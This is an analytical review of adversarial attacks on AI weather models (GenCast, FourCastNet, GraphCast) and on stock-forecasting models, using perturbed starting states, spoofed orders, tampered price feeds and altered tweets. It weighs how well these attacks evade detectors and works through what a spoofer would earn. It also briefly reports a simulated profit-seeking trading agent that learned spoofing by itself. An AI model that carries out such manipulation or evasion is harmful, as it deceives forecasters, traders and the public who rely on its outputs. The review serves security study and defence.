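Earlier attacks on diffusion models used a single noise level as a shortcut. A perturbation can't change the map much at a low noise level, because the map is almost finished, while at a high level it can change the map a lot but the result depends heavily on chance. Imgrund and colleagues instead used two levels in each step, one drawn from the upper half of the range and one from the lower half. This cut the 160 runs to eight. They improved the perturbation over 50 rounds and drew new noise in each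 round, which favours perturbations that work whatever the noise.

For the main test, they picked 100 cities at random from the world's 1,000 most populous, and a random time in 2022 for each. They then tried to raise the forecast wind, temperature or rainfall there by changing the states two days earlier. They judged the result by the median of five GenCast forecasts. An event counted as extreme if it departed from the seasonal norm by more than a threshold, which was based on the largest departures in past years and averaged over the globe. The table shows the averages.

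| Variable | Added noise needed for an extreme forecast | Change at the largest budget | Detected when just extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | +30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain in 12 hours | under 0.05% | +221 mm | 0.20% |

Most forecasters would suspect a fault if a forecast suddenly became 24.6 °C warmer, so the perturbations that were just large enough to produce an extreme event are a better guide to what an attacker might try. Cities far from the equator needed somewhat larger perturbations.

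Two earlier attacks on diffusion models, one designed for images and one for robots, never reached the extreme threshold for wind or rain within the same budget. The new way of approximating the gradient explains much of the difference. Replacing it with the single-level shortcut reduced the attack to 72% of its full effect on temperature, 59% on wind and 34% on rain.

### What the researchers limited

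In their abstract, Imgrund and colleagues write that the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements. The experiment did not limit the number of values that could change, however. A single state contains more than five million values at 65,160 grid points, and the attack was free to change all of them. It was limited in two other ways. For each variable, the changes had to average zero over the globe, and their standard deviation could not exceed a budget ε. After every round, the program enforced both limits:

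δ ← (δ − m) · min(ε, s) / s

Here m is the mean of the changes to that variable and s is their standard deviation.

To set ε, the researchers reasoned that about 100 satellites contribute to the analysis, so an average satellite accounts for about 1% of the observation error. They allowed the attacker a quarter of that, an "increase in noise" of 0.25% relative to the background error, which they estimated from GenCast's 12-hour forecasts.

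This cap is easy to misread. Independent errors add up by their squares, so a perturbation that raises the total noise by 0.25% is itself much larger than 0.25% of the background error:

√(σ_b² + ε²) = 1.0025 · σ_b, which gives ε ≈ 0.07 · σ_b

The paper doesn't show this calculation, but the result agrees with a later study. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) reran the attack and gives the budget in the original program as 0.07 in normalised units. The typical change was therefore probably about 7% of the background error, which is still small but 28 times what a reader would infer from the figure of 0.25%.

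The limit also applies to the whole globe, not to each place. An attacker who put the entire perturbation into 100 neighbouring grid points could change each value there by about 1.8 times the typical background error. Such concentrated changes would be easier to notice than the same total spread around the world.

### Hiding real events

Imgrund and colleagues also tried to remove or move three real events, using atmospheric states from two and a half days before each event's peak. GenCast had correctly forecast heavy rain from Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in May 2020. The attack removed that rain from the forecast for the target region. The forecasts for the hours in between showed the storm exhausting its rain over the sea, so the sequence would have looked believable to someone checking it in order.

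The attack on the forecast of the 2006 European heat wave was less convincing. It removed the heat, even outside the target region, but also produced summer temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea. The researchers had designed the attack to make the temperature as low as possible, and they suggest that aiming for a specific temperature would avoid this.

For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, they lowered the forecast wind at the original landfall near New Orleans and raised it at another point on the coast. The forecast track moved to the new point. Because these three cases were chosen, they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed.

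### Could a statistical test detect the attack?

If the attacker adds noise, the starting state should vary slightly more than usual. Imgrund and colleagues calculated how often the chi-square test, a standard test of variance, would detect this. They assumed that the defender knows the normal amount of noise exactly and that it never changes. Even so, the test would detect only about 3% of attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of attacks on rain. It would detect over 95% of attacks made with the two older methods, which need much more noise, in all but one case. The researchers conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence.

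That conclusion is too broad. The low detection rates apply to the smallest perturbation that produced an extreme forecast, while the changes of 30.7 m/s and 24.6 °C came from the largest budget. For wind and temperature, the largest budget adds about three times as much noise, so the same test would detect it far more often. One older method needed less than the full budget, on average, to reach the extreme threshold for temperature, and the test would detect even these smaller perturbations in 46% of cases.

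The test also doesn't account for how the noise is arranged, so it could miss a perturbation that breaks the usual relationship between wind and pressure but barely changes the total variance. Imgrund and colleagues accept that a check for physical inconsistencies might work better, though real observations don't fit the physics perfectly, and extreme weather looks unusual by definition. The variance test would do worse in practice than in their calculation, because no weather service knows its normal noise exactly.

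### Attacks on FourCastNet

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model that makes a single forecast without diffusion. They tried to make its next-day forecast resemble the weather five days ahead. Such a target is useful because it is a real state of the atmosphere and so looks natural.

With no limits on the perturbation, the forecast temperatures came closer to the false target than to the true temperatures for the next day. Perturbing only the temperature two metres above the ground gave a similar result. In a third test, Arif and colleagues confined the changes to a patch over South America and penalised sharp edges, because the patch was plainly visible on the map without this penalty. The forecast for the region changed, but it did not match the target. They suspect that the model mixes information from neighbouring areas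 and so dilutes a local perturbation.

The paper describes its perturbations as smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates well. Measured over the whole state, the temperature-only perturbation was 0.565 times as large as the noise, and the South American one was 0.105 times as large. But according to the paper's formula, the noise covers all 20 weather variables, while the attack changed only one. For each value it changed, the temperature-only perturbation was therefore about 2.5 times as large as the noise. The South American perturbation was about twice as large as the noise for each value it changed, since it covered only about 6% of the grid.

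The study shows that FourCastNet reacts much more strongly to a chosen pattern than to random noise of the same overall size, but it doesn't show that the changes would be hard to notice. The attack changes temperature but leaves wind and pressure as they were, a combination that ordinary data assimilation would be unlikely to produce. The study presents its forecasts mainly as maps, with no table of forecast errors, so its attack is hard to compare with the one on GenCast.

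### Moving the track of a cyclone

Emergency planners want to know where a cyclone will go. A weather model produces maps of pressure and wind, and a separate program has to find the cyclone in them. Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) attacked the two steps together in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*. The weather model was GraphCast, also from Google DeepMind, and the program was TempestExtremes, which finds cyclones by fixed rules. In one scenario, an attacker moves the forecast track of Hurricane Maria towards a region with many oil refineries to profit from the reaction of energy markets.

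TempestExtremes detects cyclones using fixed rules, which have no usable gradient, so the researchers trained a surrogate neural network to imitate it. Cyclones occupy less than 0.01% of the map, and at first the surrogate produced false detections all over the world. The researchers solved this by training it to recognise a small area around each cyclone's centre instead of a single point.

They then attacked in two places. In the simpler attack, the intruder alters GraphCast's finished forecast before TempestExtremes reads it. In 9.5-day forecasts of ten major cyclones, this produced 75% of the tracks the intruder wanted. An intruder who can rewrite the finished forecast doesn't need to exploit any weakness in the weather model, so this result is only weak evidence about the safety of GraphCast itself.

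In the harder attack, the intruder changes only the two starting states. The program first computes a false forecast that would give the desired track, then searches for starting states that make GraphCast produce a similar one, and then adjusts those states using the surrogate. This attack produced about 65% of the desired tracks, compared with 4% for the best rival method. About 24% of the predicted tracks were false alarms.

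A track counted as a success if at least half of its positions were within two degrees, or about 220 km, of the target. In tests on Hurricane Zeta of 2020, the attack could not move the storm to tracks that were on average 755 km and 480 km away, but it succeeded for tracks 240 km and 180 km away. The criterion is generous, because the 180 km track was on average within the margin to begin with, so the unaltered forecast might also have passed. The attack could make Zeta disappear from the forecast altogether. Hiding a storm thus seems easier than moving it to a chosen place, which is worrying because a missed warning can lead to more deaths than a false one.

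The changes to the starting states were also large in places. Deng and colleagues let each value move by up to three times its standard deviation. Some altered heights for the 300-hectopascal pressure surface, which lies about 9 km up, were about 770 metres above the highest in their real cyclone data. A simple check against past extremes would have detected this, though the researchers call the excess slight.

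The researchers also tested a more elaborate detector, which learns the main patterns in clean weather data and raises an alarm when a new state doesn't fit them. With the threshold set so that about 5% of clean states would trigger a false alarm, the detector found 30% of the attacks. At a 2% threshold it found 10%, and at 1% it found none. The researchers then used examples of the attack to decide which variables should count for more. This raised the detection rate to 80% at the 5% threshold and 70% at the 2% threshold, but it stayed at zero at 1%. The test included only ten cyclones, so each one accounts for ten percentage points. The researchers also tested the improved detector on the same type of attack they had used to tune it, so an attacker who knew about the detector might find a way around it.

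### Could an attacker do this in practice?

An attacker needs little computing power. The attack on GraphCast took about nine minutes per case on one graphics card, well within the six hours between successive weather states. An attacker can also easily get access to a model, since developers have published the parameters of GenCast, GraphCast and many others.

But a weather service may use a different model, or a version trained further on its own data, and an attack that works on the published model may not work on that one. When Ueyama and colleagues applied perturbations designed for GenCast to GraphCast, they reduced the forecast rainfall in cases from India and Brazil, but in a case from Japan the reduction was too small for the attack to succeed. Learning about a secret model by trial and error would also be very slow. Imgrund and colleagues note that 1,000 attempts, a low number for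 such attacks, would take 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours.

The attacker also has to know the starting state in advance. In the experiments, the program calculated each perturbation from the true state. A real attacker would have to calculate it before the satellite took its measurements, using a forecast of those measurements. Imgrund and colleagues suggest doing this, but a perturbation calculated from a slightly wrong state would probably be less effective.

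All three attacks used ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather, as their starting data. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the preliminary version of ERA5 comes out about five days late, so live forecasts have to start from other analyses. These differ from ERA5 in their averages, their fine detail and the balance between variables, and AI models trained on ERA5 generally make larger errors when they start from them. The models might be more or less sensitive to attack in live use than they were in these tests.

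The largest gap between these attacks and a real one is that they change the finished analysis, whereas a satellite operator can change only the measurements that go into it. Imgrund and colleagues argue that their perturbation budget is realistic because it is smaller than the share of noise that one satellite contributes, but this argument addresses only the perturbation's size, not its shape. Data assimilation spreads each reading over the surrounding area and adjusts the wind to match the temperature, as the North Pacific example shows. The attacker would have to find false readings that produce the intended pattern after assimilation, and for some patterns, no such readings may exist.

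A single ground station would give an attacker even less control, so the kind of tampering that French authorities suspected at a Paris airport threatens local temperature records more than global forecasts.

Finally, weather services keep issuing new forecasts. A service that starts one every six hours would issue seven more in the two days between the attack and the false storm's predicted arrival. Each would include new, unaltered observations, so the storm might vanish from the next forecast. Forecasters are used to forecasts changing from run to run, and might wait for the next one before acting. An attacker would need to keep altering the data until people had made their decisions.

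Imgrund and colleagues point out that persistence could also help the attacker. Each analysis carries over part of the previous one, so a series of smaller changes might achieve the same effect and be harder to detect. The thermometer example supports this for places with few other instruments, but much less for places with many.

These obstacles put the attack out of reach of ordinary criminals. A state that operates its own weather satellites would be a more plausible attacker, because it would already have the access and other countries' weather services use its data. But even such a state would first have to find a way to get its perturbation through data assimilation, which none of the three studies attempted.

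### Are physics-based models safer?

The atmosphere is chaotic, which means two almost identical states become less alike over time, until they differ as much as two randomly chosen days in the same season. A physics-based model has to reproduce this, so it turns small changes in the starting state into large changes in the forecast, although some patterns of change grow quickly and others fade.

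In 2002, Ross Hoffman proposed using this property to control the weather by making small, carefully designed changes to the atmosphere (cited in Ueyama et al.). Other researchers have since explored the idea with physics-based models. Some of these models come with an adjoint, a companion program that calculates how each starting value affects the forecast. An attacker can get much the same information from an adjoint as from the gradient of a neural network.

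If the real atmosphere would amplify a perturbation in the same way as the AI model, a good physics-based model should be vulnerable too. Otherwise, the attack exploits a flaw that the AI model picked up in training, and a physics-based model should resist it.

The size of the effect on GenCast suggests a flaw in the model. If errors doubled every day, a perturbation of 7% of the typical background error would grow to only 28% of it in two days, and typical 12-hour forecast errors are far smaller than 30 m/s. This rough calculation isn't conclusive, because a carefully chosen pattern would grow faster than a typical error and the attacker could concentrate it in one place.

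Ueyama and colleagues wanted to find changes to the atmosphere that would reduce extreme rain, and ran the GenCast attack for comparison on all 219 events in 2022 that met their definition of extreme. The attack could change only temperature and wind, 12 hours before the rain. It removed 95% of the forecast rain in the target regions, but in a way that made little physical sense. Its largest changes were high in the atmosphere, while rain of this kind depends mainly on the lower and middle levels. In some cases the rain vanished without any increase nearby, although moisture that doesn't fall in one place would normally fall somewhere else. The attack also moved GenCast's internal calculations far from those for real weather.

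Their own method changes the atmosphere less directly. It nudges GenCast's forecast at each stage of noise removal, so the result stays closer to the kinds of weather the model was trained on. At one setting, it removed 80% of the rain and caused about a fifth as much error outside the target region as the attack did. Rain increased in neighbouring areas, as one would expect. In the three cases shown, the changes carried over to GraphCast somewhat better than the attack's did.

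An attacker could borrow this idea from Ueyama and colleagues, who were not trying to build a better attack. The attacker's changes would have a smaller effect but look more natural, and they might work on several models. Physics-based models might also be vulnerable to them.

The researchers did not test either method on a physics-based model, which they say is difficult because such a model needs a starting state in which pressure, wind and temperature are in balance. A perturbation that upsets this balance may fade quickly. This gives physics-based models some natural protection against crude attacks, but no one has yet measured how much.

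### Do AI models handle small errors realistically?

The attacks would be one symptom of a general weakness if AI models got the growth of all small errors wrong, but the evidence on this is mixed. Toedtli and colleagues review studies in which AI models blurred fine detail, which affects how errors grow, or responded to changes in the starting state in physically unrealistic ways. In one study, a data assimilation system based on surface pressure readings worked well with a physics-based model but drifted away from reality with an AI model. In another, the gradients of an AI model agreed well with those of a physics-based model.

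Their own experiment supported using the AI model. They ran a data assimilation system for a month with real observations, including satellite data. A physics-based model produced the main forecast, and they used a set of 20 slightly different forecasts to estimate its uncertainty and decide how much weight to give each observation. The physics-based model produced this set in one run, and GraphCast produced it in another. With GraphCast, the forecasts in the set spread apart by about the same amount, and the main forecast was at least as accurate, except near the top of the model's atmosphere.

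This is good evidence that GraphCast handles ordinary errors well over six hours, the length of each forecast in the experiment, but weaker evidence that it can withstand an attack. The 20 forecasts differed in ways that reflect normal uncertainty, whereas an attacker searches through millions of possible changes for the few that the model handles badly.

### Forecasting directly from observations

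Some newer AI systems also handle data assimilation, while others skip it. Seo and colleagues built a system that handles it by adjusting the starting state until the AI model's own short forecast agrees with the latest observations. The system uses the forecasting model's gradient to work out the adjustment.

Researchers tested how the system responds to observations by giving it made-up temperatures for a few points over the Tibetan Plateau, up to 5 °C too warm or too cold. The forecast's starting state shifted in the same direction, roughly in proportion to the false readings, including at nearby points without any readings. Outside the region, the change stayed below about 0.08 °C. Over the following ten days, the difference between the warm and cold versions shrank but did not disappear.

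The false readings had a mostly local effect that faded with time, which is somewhat reassuring. But the researchers were not simulating an attack. They moved all the readings by the same amount on a single date and did not search for a harmful pattern. In this design, the AI model makes the forecast and also helps decide how far to trust each observation, so a flaw in the model could affect both.

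Systems that forecast directly from observations, like ECMWF's prototype, would remove the attacker's hardest problem. Imgrund and colleagues point out that an attacker could calculate how each measurement affects the forecast, without having to work out how to get a pattern through a separate assimilation system. The limits on the attack would also be simpler. Someone who controlled one satellite could change only that satellite's readings, within the range the quality checks allow.

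A model trained on years of raw observations might learn to discount readings that disagree with the rest, since real instruments often fail. But it would have learned this from accidental faults, not deliberate attacks. It would also be harder to correct by hand. In ordinary data assimilation, engineers who distrust a satellite can raise σ_o, the assumed size of its errors, and its readings will count for less in the next analysis. In a model that works directly from observations, the satellite's influence is spread across millions of parameters, so engineers might have to leave out its data altogether or retrain the model.

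## Can stock-price forecasts and trading models be manipulated?

Researchers have fooled stock-forecasting models with small share orders, slight changes to a price feed and a single added tweet. They tested these attacks on historical data, so the false signals couldn't move the real price and other traders couldn't respond. Whether an attacker could make money this way in a live market depends largely on how many firms would act on the same false signal, which outsiders don't know.

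### What trading models read

Most price-forecasting models use past prices and trading volumes. Models that forecast only seconds ahead often also use the order book, the exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell. A trader adds to the book by placing a limit order, which is an offer to buy shares at or below a set price, or to sell at or above one. The order stays in the book until someone accepts it or the trader cancels it. Other models use news and social media posts, which software converts into numbers.

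Outsiders can add to price records, order books and public commentary about companies, and the law restricts them more by purpose than by identity. Every trade enters the price record and every displayed limit order enters the order book, and ordinary trading is legal. Anyone may post an opinion about a company, but spreading false news to move its share price is generally illegal. Someone who breaks into a broker's or data vendor's systems can also falsify prices without trading, which is a crime.

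### Spoofing and the law

Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. Someone who wants to sell shares at a good price might place large buy orders slightly below the market. Other traders see strong demand and bid higher, and the spoofer sells to them and cancels the buy orders. Traders call it layering when the false orders are spread over several prices.

The trick works on very simple forecasts. A common short-term signal compares the number of shares wanted at the best buying price, V_b, with the number on offer at the best selling price, V_a:

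I = (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a)

If buyers want 3,000 shares and sellers offer 1,000, the imbalance I is 0.5, which suggests that the price will rise. A false order to sell 5,000 more changes I to −0.33, which suggests a fall. But orders at the best price are executed first, so the spoofer may end up selling the 5,000 shares. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) explains that spoofers therefore place their orders further from the best price, where the orders are less likely to execute but can still influence other traders.

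In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans spoofing in futures and related markets, and defines it by the intent to cancel an order before it executes. For shares, authorities also rely on older, more general bans on manipulation and fraud. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price.

Cancelling an order is not illegal in itself. Honest traders do it all the time as prices change, so the authorities have to show what the trader intended. That is hard when a program chose the orders. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulated trader, told only to maximise profit, that learned spoofing by itself, provided it could place and cancel limit orders. In another simulation, a program learned to make its spoofing look like market making, the ordinary business of offering to buy and sell at the same time.

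*Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) describes an attack that it says is not market manipulation. Every attack order had a reasonable chance of executing, and the program cancelled orders only when they were out of date. A real trader who used such orders to mislead others might still break the law, because general bans on manipulation can also cover orders that execute.

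### Fooling a model through the order book

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) tested whether carefully chosen orders could mislead a short-term forecast. They used order-book data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from the Nasdaq exchange in September and October 2019. At each moment, they reduced the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices to one number, the size-weighted average:

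SWA = Σ pᵢ·sᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Here pᵢ is a price and sᵢ is the number of shares traders want to buy or sell at that price. The researchers trained a linear model and two kinds of neural network for each stock. Each model received one minute of these averages (6,000 values) and forecast whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

The attacker could place orders for whole shares at any of the 20 prices, worth up to $100,000 in total. In the simulation, each order stayed in the order book until a trade took place at its price. The table shows the range across the three models for each stock.

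| Share | Accuracy on clean data | Accuracy under attack | Average value of attacker's orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 34.7% to 36.6% | 7.2% to 21.8% | $10,340 to $26,808 |
| General Electric | 35.7% to 36.9% | 9.9% to 20.6% | $12,580 to $34,513 |
| Nvidia | 34.2% to 37.1% | 27.6% to 35.6% | $5,327 to $53,805 |

The models were only slightly more accurate than random guessing, which would be right 33.3% of the time. Goldblum and colleagues say such a small advantage is normal even for profitable models. Random orders worth more than $2 million lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points, much less than a deliberately chosen pattern of orders can.

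Nvidia was harder to attack than Ford because its shares traded less and cost more, about $180 at the time against $9. The attacker can't order a fraction of a share, so it could only adjust the value of its Nvidia orders in steps of about $180. A share split would lower the price and weaken that protection.

The accuracy figures under attack overstate what a real attacker could do. An attacker can push a model well below chance only by knowing the right answer and steering the model away from it. Someone who doesn't know the future could at best make the model always forecast a rise, which would still be right about a third of the time. The researchers call their scenario "entirely unrealistic". They acknowledge this problem, and also that their attacker knew the model's parameters and saw the whole minute of data before choosing the first order.

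In a second test, they therefore looked for a single sequence of orders that would push many past forecasts for Ford towards a chosen answer, then replayed it on new data and on other models. A sequence prepared on the linear model fooled the first neural network in 24% of cases and the second in 31%. A sequence prepared on the first network fooled the second in 40%. These rates count only forecasts that were correct before the attack and differed from the attacker's target. The orders amounted to about 1% of the shares in the book.

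The network fooled most often in this test had seemed the hardest to fool on Ford when the attacker used the network's own gradient. As with TimeMoE in the earlier tests of foundation models, the failure of a gradient attack did not mean the model was safe.

Goldblum and colleagues note that the sequences resemble human spoofing. To suggest a fall, for example, the program placed sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. But the researchers compared their attack only with random orders, so it is unclear how much it improves on what an experienced spoofer could already do.

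The targeted model was also easier to attack because it used a size-weighted average, which a large order changes even if nobody trades. A model that used only the prices of completed trades would not be affected by the order until someone accepted it.

Miot (2021), in *Adversarial trading*, reached a similar result in a simulated market, where misleading orders harmed some of the participants.

In more recent work, Fabre and Challet trained a neural network to forecast Bitcoin and Ether price moves one second ahead on the Coinbase exchange, then calculated what a spoofer could expect to gain from each order, allowing for the risk that it would execute. By this measure, 31% of large orders placed over four days could have spoofed the market. Spoofers didn't necessarily place them, since an honest order of the same size and price would have the same effect. But the result suggests that opportunities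 for spoofing are common on cryptocurrency exchanges, which, the researchers point out, lack the surveillance of traditional markets.

### One false pattern for a live price feed

An attacker who controls the data feed doesn't need to place orders. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) considers an intruder between a broker and a trading program, a dishonest broker, and an intruder who has taken over a broker's systems. Each attacker slightly changes the prices the program receives without changing the true market price.

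Prices change too fast for the attacker to compute a new perturbation for each forecast. The researchers therefore searched for one perturbation, v, that would work on most inputs x:

F_θ(x + v) = "rise" for as many x as possible, with ‖v‖ ≤ ε

Researchers attacked three neural networks that used 25 minutes of prices and volumes to forecast whether a share would rise or fall over the next five minutes. On unaltered data, the networks were right about two-thirds of the time. The researchers prepared the attack on 120 samples from three days in January 2018 and then tested it on the following six weeks.

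The perturbation changed prices by about 0.02%, or 3.6 cents on a $141 share. Across five large companies, it made the models forecast a rise more than 92% of the time on average, although prices rose in half of the test cases. Random changes of the same size altered the share of "rise" forecasts by no more than two percentage points on average. A perturbation prepared for one network also worked on the other two, with success rates of 93% to 95% for IBM and Apple.

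A change of 0.02% is nearly a fifth of the movement that the model forecasts. A share that typically moves 1% in a trading day of six and a half hours moves only about 0.11% in five minutes. The three networks also used the same code to prepare their inputs, which the researchers suggest is why the perturbation transferred so well. A firm that prepares its data differently might not be vulnerable to it.

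The attack was weakest in the fifth week, when the market fell sharply and a false forecast of a rise would probably have cost a victim the most.

The attack also faces the problem that Su and colleagues studied, because successive forecasts share most of their readings. The 25-minute pattern was tested on separate samples, but in live use the attacker would have to rewrite readings already sent or settle for controlling roughly one forecast every 25 minutes.

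A later study, *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025), attacked a more modern network, N-HiTS, trained on daily prices from 360 large US companies. Luszczynski argues that an attacker cares more about the trend of a forecast than about its average error. Changing each day's price by up to 2% of the share's median price doubled the slope of the forecast, from about 3.4 to 6.8 cents a day. The average error rose only slightly, from 2.15 to 2.26, so a user who monitored just the error would have noticed little. A detector trained to spot the altered data was right 52% to 56% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

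This undergraduate project tested a single model, and the attacker had full access to it. The program also chose the false prices for 300 days at once, so changes on early days could depend on later prices. Daily closing prices of large companies are available from many sources, so a user could easily check them.

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of security and trust in financial AI, describes an attack that changes only the most influential day in a 30-day window of Google's share price. This attack also requires full access to the model, and its developers did not test it on other models either.

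Training models to resist attacks looks more promising in newer studies. When Nehemya and colleagues retrained a model on attacked data, it became harder to fool but much worse at forecasting. In *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025), similar training improved results on real market data. *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026) also reports better robustness and profits for a trading program trained against a simulated opponent. These studies don't directly contradict the earlier one. For one thing, hedging means choosing positions that offset a risk, which a program can do well without forecasting whether a share will rise.

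### One changed word in a tweet

In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three models that used tweets and past prices to forecast whether a share would rise or fall the next day. Their data covered 88 shares from 2014 to 2016. A real attacker can't edit other people's tweets, so the researchers added a new one that quoted an existing tweet with one word changed. In their example, the original tweet said a company's details were "expected to be filled in on Tuesday". Replacing "filled" with "exercised" changed the forecast from a rise to a fall.

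The added tweet changed 12% to 20% of the forecasts, depending on the model and the search method. Random changes succeeded in 4.5% to 12% of cases, so searching gave only a small advantage on one of the models. Changing more words or adding more tweets helped only a little. Replacing the original tweet worked much better, but an ordinary user can't do that.

The researchers also simulated an investor with $10,000 who bought each stock that one of the models predicted would rise and sold it a day later. After about two years, the investor had 75% of the money left without the attack and 43% with it. The attack cost the investor $3,200, but the strategy lost money even without it. Few people would keep using such a model, so the result is weak evidence of how much the attack would harm a profitable one.

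The test also favored the attacker, because the researchers attacked only correct forecasts, and a real attacker wouldn't know which ones those were. If they did the same in the trading simulation, the simulation overstates the loss, because some real attacks would turn a wrong forecast into a right one.

More recent studies examine trading agents built on language models. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), invented news misled such agents in 62% of cases on average. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that some arrangements of several agents can reduce the effect of misleading posts.

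### What would the attacker earn?

An attacker who manipulates a forecast makes money only if the victims trade on it, their trades move the price, and the attacker's gains from that move exceed all the costs.

Suppose an attacker buys 10,000 shares of a stock and then places false buy orders for another 20,000 slightly below the market price. Some firms' models forecast a rise, so the firms buy, which raises the price. The attacker then sells the 10,000 shares at the higher price and cancels the false orders.

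Buying and selling the 10,000 shares costs 2 cents a share, or $200. This covers fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the effect of the attacker's own trades on the price. In one attempt out of 20, someone sells to the attacker before the false orders are cancelled, and the attacker loses 10 cents on each of the 20,000 shares. This $2,000 loss adds an average of $100 per attempt, bringing the average total cost to $300.

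Suppose also that the attack fools 40% of the firms with similar models, and that each fooled firm pushes the price up by half a cent. The 40% figure is about the highest rate in the second test by Goldblum and colleagues.

| Firms with similar models | Firms fooled | Price rise | Gain before costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 cent | $100 | −$200 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 cents | $200 | −$100 |
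| 20 | 8 | 4 cents | $400 | +$100 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 cents | $1,000 | +$700 |

The attacker breaks even when six firms are fooled and the price rises by 3 cents. The attacker's profit or loss therefore depends mainly on how far the victims move the price, which depends on how many of them use similar models and how much they buy. None of the three experiments measured this price movement. Goldblum and colleagues found that their false orders cost less than $1 on average, but they left out transaction fees and any gain from the victims' reaction.

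With 20 similar firms, the $100 profit also becomes a $100 loss if rival traders notice that the share is overpriced and sell enough to halve the rise, or if the false orders execute in three attempts out of 20 instead of one. A one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 million fine costs another $100 per attempt on average, which reduces the profit to zero. An attacker who wants to earn $100,000 at $100 a time has to succeed about 1,000 times, which leaves a long record for investigators.

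An attack that moves the price by less than the cost of trading is unprofitable no matter how many shares the attacker buys. If the move is larger, buying more shares increases the profit at first, but selling a large position starts to push the price back down.

Some manipulation doesn't need to fool a model at all, because trades themselves move the price. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) simulated a trader who starts and ends with no shares and tries to profit only from the effect of the trades. An order of size v moves the price by

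f(v) = θ · v^δ

upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. The researchers set δ to 0.1, so an order of 15 units moves the price only 1.31 times as far as an order of one unit. The trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases and then sell everything at once without pushing it down nearly as far.

The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of each method. When price swings were small or moderate, several methods made a profit, including a learning program that knew nothing about the formula. But when the swings matched an estimate from Microsoft's 2018 share price, no method made a statistically significant profit, even with full knowledge of the simulated market. A method that had to estimate the market's behaviour from 5,000 earlier simulated orders made a significant loss in a third of its repeated tests.

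In this model, larger random swings don't change the average profit of a fixed strategy, because the swings cancel out over many attempts, but they do make the profit hard to detect and a good strategy hard to learn. Whether the average profit is positive depends on the formula relating an order's size to its effect on the price. If the effect were proportional to size, every such round trip would lose money at the costs the researchers assumed. They also assumed that the effect is permanent. In a real market, part of it may fade before the trader can sell, which could reduce the profit.

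### How markets differ from the weather

Because people trade on price forecasts, a false one can partly come true. If u is the price change that would have happened anyway and r is the forecast change, the actual change is roughly

y = u + a·r

where a measures how strongly the people who follow the forecast move the price. If a is 0.5, a false forecast of a 10-cent rise produces a real rise of 5 cents. The price may fall back when these buyers sell, but by then the attacker may have sold too.

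Comparing the forecast with the outcome is therefore a weaker check for stock prices than for weather. Someone who looks at the price a few minutes later may conclude that the model was partly right. The price after the 5-cent rise also enters the historical record as genuine, because people traded at it.

Rival traders limit how far an attack can move a share price, since anyone who thinks a share is overpriced can profit by selling it. A firm that keeps losing money on a certain pattern of orders will also change its model or stop using it, so an attack that works one month may fail the next.

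Stock-price models are also often wrong without any attack, which makes an attack hard to recognise. The models of Goldblum and colleagues were wrong about two times out of three, though a trader might still profit from a model with that error rate. A firm needs about 1,000 independent forecasts to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, an accuracy of 36% from the 33% expected from guessing. A model that makes a forecast every ten seconds produces that many in under three hours, while a model that makes one each trading day needs about four years. Slow attacks on daily forecasts could therefore go unnoticed for much longer, although they also give the attacker fewer chances to profit.

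### Is the danger overstated?

The danger is probably smaller than these experiments suggest. Trading firms keep their models secret, and they use different data, forecast over different periods and trade by different rules. Goldblum and colleagues point out that the forecast is only one part of a trading system. Whether the system trades also depends on separate rules that account for costs and legal limits, so a small change in the forecast may not lead to any trade.

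Surveillance also makes manipulation harder in regulated markets. Exchanges look for suspicious patterns of orders, and their records can help investigators trace the account behind each order. Markets could also reduce the influence of false orders. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a study of controls on automated traders, mentions a proposal to hide part of the order book and tests caps that have a similar purpose. However, hiding orders would also deprive honest traders of information they use.

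Nehemya and colleagues are more worried. They argue that secrecy could make models more alike, because amateurs who can't see how professional systems work may copy the few that are public. A perturbation that works on a popular open-source program might then work against many of its users. They also think changes as small as the ones they tested could pass for ordinary data errors.

The stronger part of this argument concerns shared data vendors. Someone who takes over a vendor's feed can reach all its customers at once and doesn't risk having false orders accepted. In the invented example, this would remove $100 of the cost and could greatly increase the number of victims. The attacker would still have to break in and go unnoticed, and a firm that compares two independent feeds could catch the false prices. Nehemya and colleagues suggest this defence, but warn that a second feed costs money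 and that even untampered feeds differ slightly, for example in timing.

Herding, in which traders follow one another, could spread the damage to firms whose models the attacker never fooled. If a few programs buy and the price rises, programs that follow trends may buy too. In the example, four fooled firms and four that follow them would move the price as far as eight fooled firms. Nehemya and colleagues warn of such a cascade but did not simulate one. Other programs bet that a sudden rise will reverse, and their trades work against a cascade.

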